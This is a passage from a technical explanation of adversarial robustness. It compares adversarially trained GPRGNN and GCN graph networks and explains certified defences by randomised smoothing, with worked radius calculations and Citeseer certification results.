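The attacks used each model's own gradients. The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost less than four points under the attack it had trained against, while the ordinary GCN lost almost 27. The same GPRGNN lost about 13 points when the attacker had no per-node limit, so part of its protection was specific to the training attack. A GPRGNN trained without the limit did better against the unlimited attacker, scoring 64.3%, but slightly worse when the limit applied.

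The choice of training attack also affects what the model learns from the graph. In a small friendship network, a GPRGNN trained against attacks without a limit per node learned to almost ignore the links, while one trained with the limit still used them. A model that ignores the links is hard to attack through them, but there is then little reason to use a graph model.

### Certificates by randomised smoothing

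All the results so far leave open the possibility of a better attack. A certificate rules this out for a particular input and budget by proving that no permitted change can alter the answer. Randomised smoothing is the most common way to get a certificate for a large network. The defender makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common label.

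Smoothing works because a small change to the image hardly affects the set of noisy copies. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, the copies of the original and altered images mostly cover the same region, so the shares of the labels can't differ much. In 2019 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues proved the exact limit. If the top label has a probability p of more than one half, no change with an ℓ2 norm below

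R = σ · Φ⁻¹(p)

can replace it. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.9, it gives 1.28, so the certified radius R is 0.64 on images with pixel values from 0 to 1.

The certificate doesn't cover every change within the usual budgets of 8/255 and 4/255. A change spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image reaches a length of 0.64 when each value moves by about 2.9 brightness levels out of 255. For a typical ImageNet input with 150,528 values, 0.4 of a level is enough. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) also notes that certified radii are usually smaller than changes people can't see.

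More noise does not always increase the radius, because it also makes the image harder to classify. If the defender doubles σ to 1.0 and p falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the radius shrinks from 0.64 to 0.52. Cohen and colleagues certified correct labels for 49% of ImageNet photographs at a radius of 0.5. A standard network of the design they used labels about 76% of unaltered photographs correctly, but with no guarantee.

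Smoothing is also slow, because the defender has to estimate p by classifying many noisy copies of the input. Since p is only an estimate, the guarantee holds only with high probability. If all the copies get the same label and the defender wants 99.9% confidence, the radius is at most about 2.5σ with 1,000 copies and about 3.8σ with 100,000, so a hundred times as much computation increases the radius by only about half.

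An attacker can also go outside the certified radius. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021) describes the Shadow Attack as breaking certified defences. The attack makes smooth changes that are large by the usual norms but hard for people to notice. The mathematics still holds because these changes fall outside the certified radius, but the attack shows that the radius doesn't cover every change a person would miss.

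For graphs, the noise consists of random changes to the links. Gosch and colleagues deleted each existing link with a probability of 60% and added each missing one with a probability of 1%. They classified 100,000 such graphs and checked whether a node's most common label was certain to survive a given number of changes, at a significance level of 5%. These are the accuracies on Citeseer in per cent, where a certified node must also have the right label:

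| Model | No smoothing | Smoothed | Certified for 3 added links | Certified for 5 deleted links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN, ordinary training | 72.0 | 38.3 | 1.7 | 4.8 |
| GPRGNN, ordinary training | 74.2 | 56.2 | 44.1 | 46.1 |
| GPRGNN, adversarial training | 73.7 | 72.3 | 69.1 | 69.8 |

Smoothing reduced the ordinary GCN's accuracy by almost half and certified hardly any of its correct answers. In a graph of 3,000 nodes, a 1% chance of adding each missing link gives every node about 30 false neighbours, which far outnumber the few real ones. The adversarially trained GPRGNN lost less than two points of accuracy.

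A classifier could still achieve high certified accuracy by relying too little on the links. One that used only each paper's words would give that paper the same label on all 100,000 graphs, so every label would be certified against any change to the links. Some of the certified answers may also be over-robust, because three new citations are a large change for a paper with one or two links. Researchers would need to compare the GPRGNN with a words-only classifier to tell whether the GPRGNN has learned to recognise false links or just to disregard most links.
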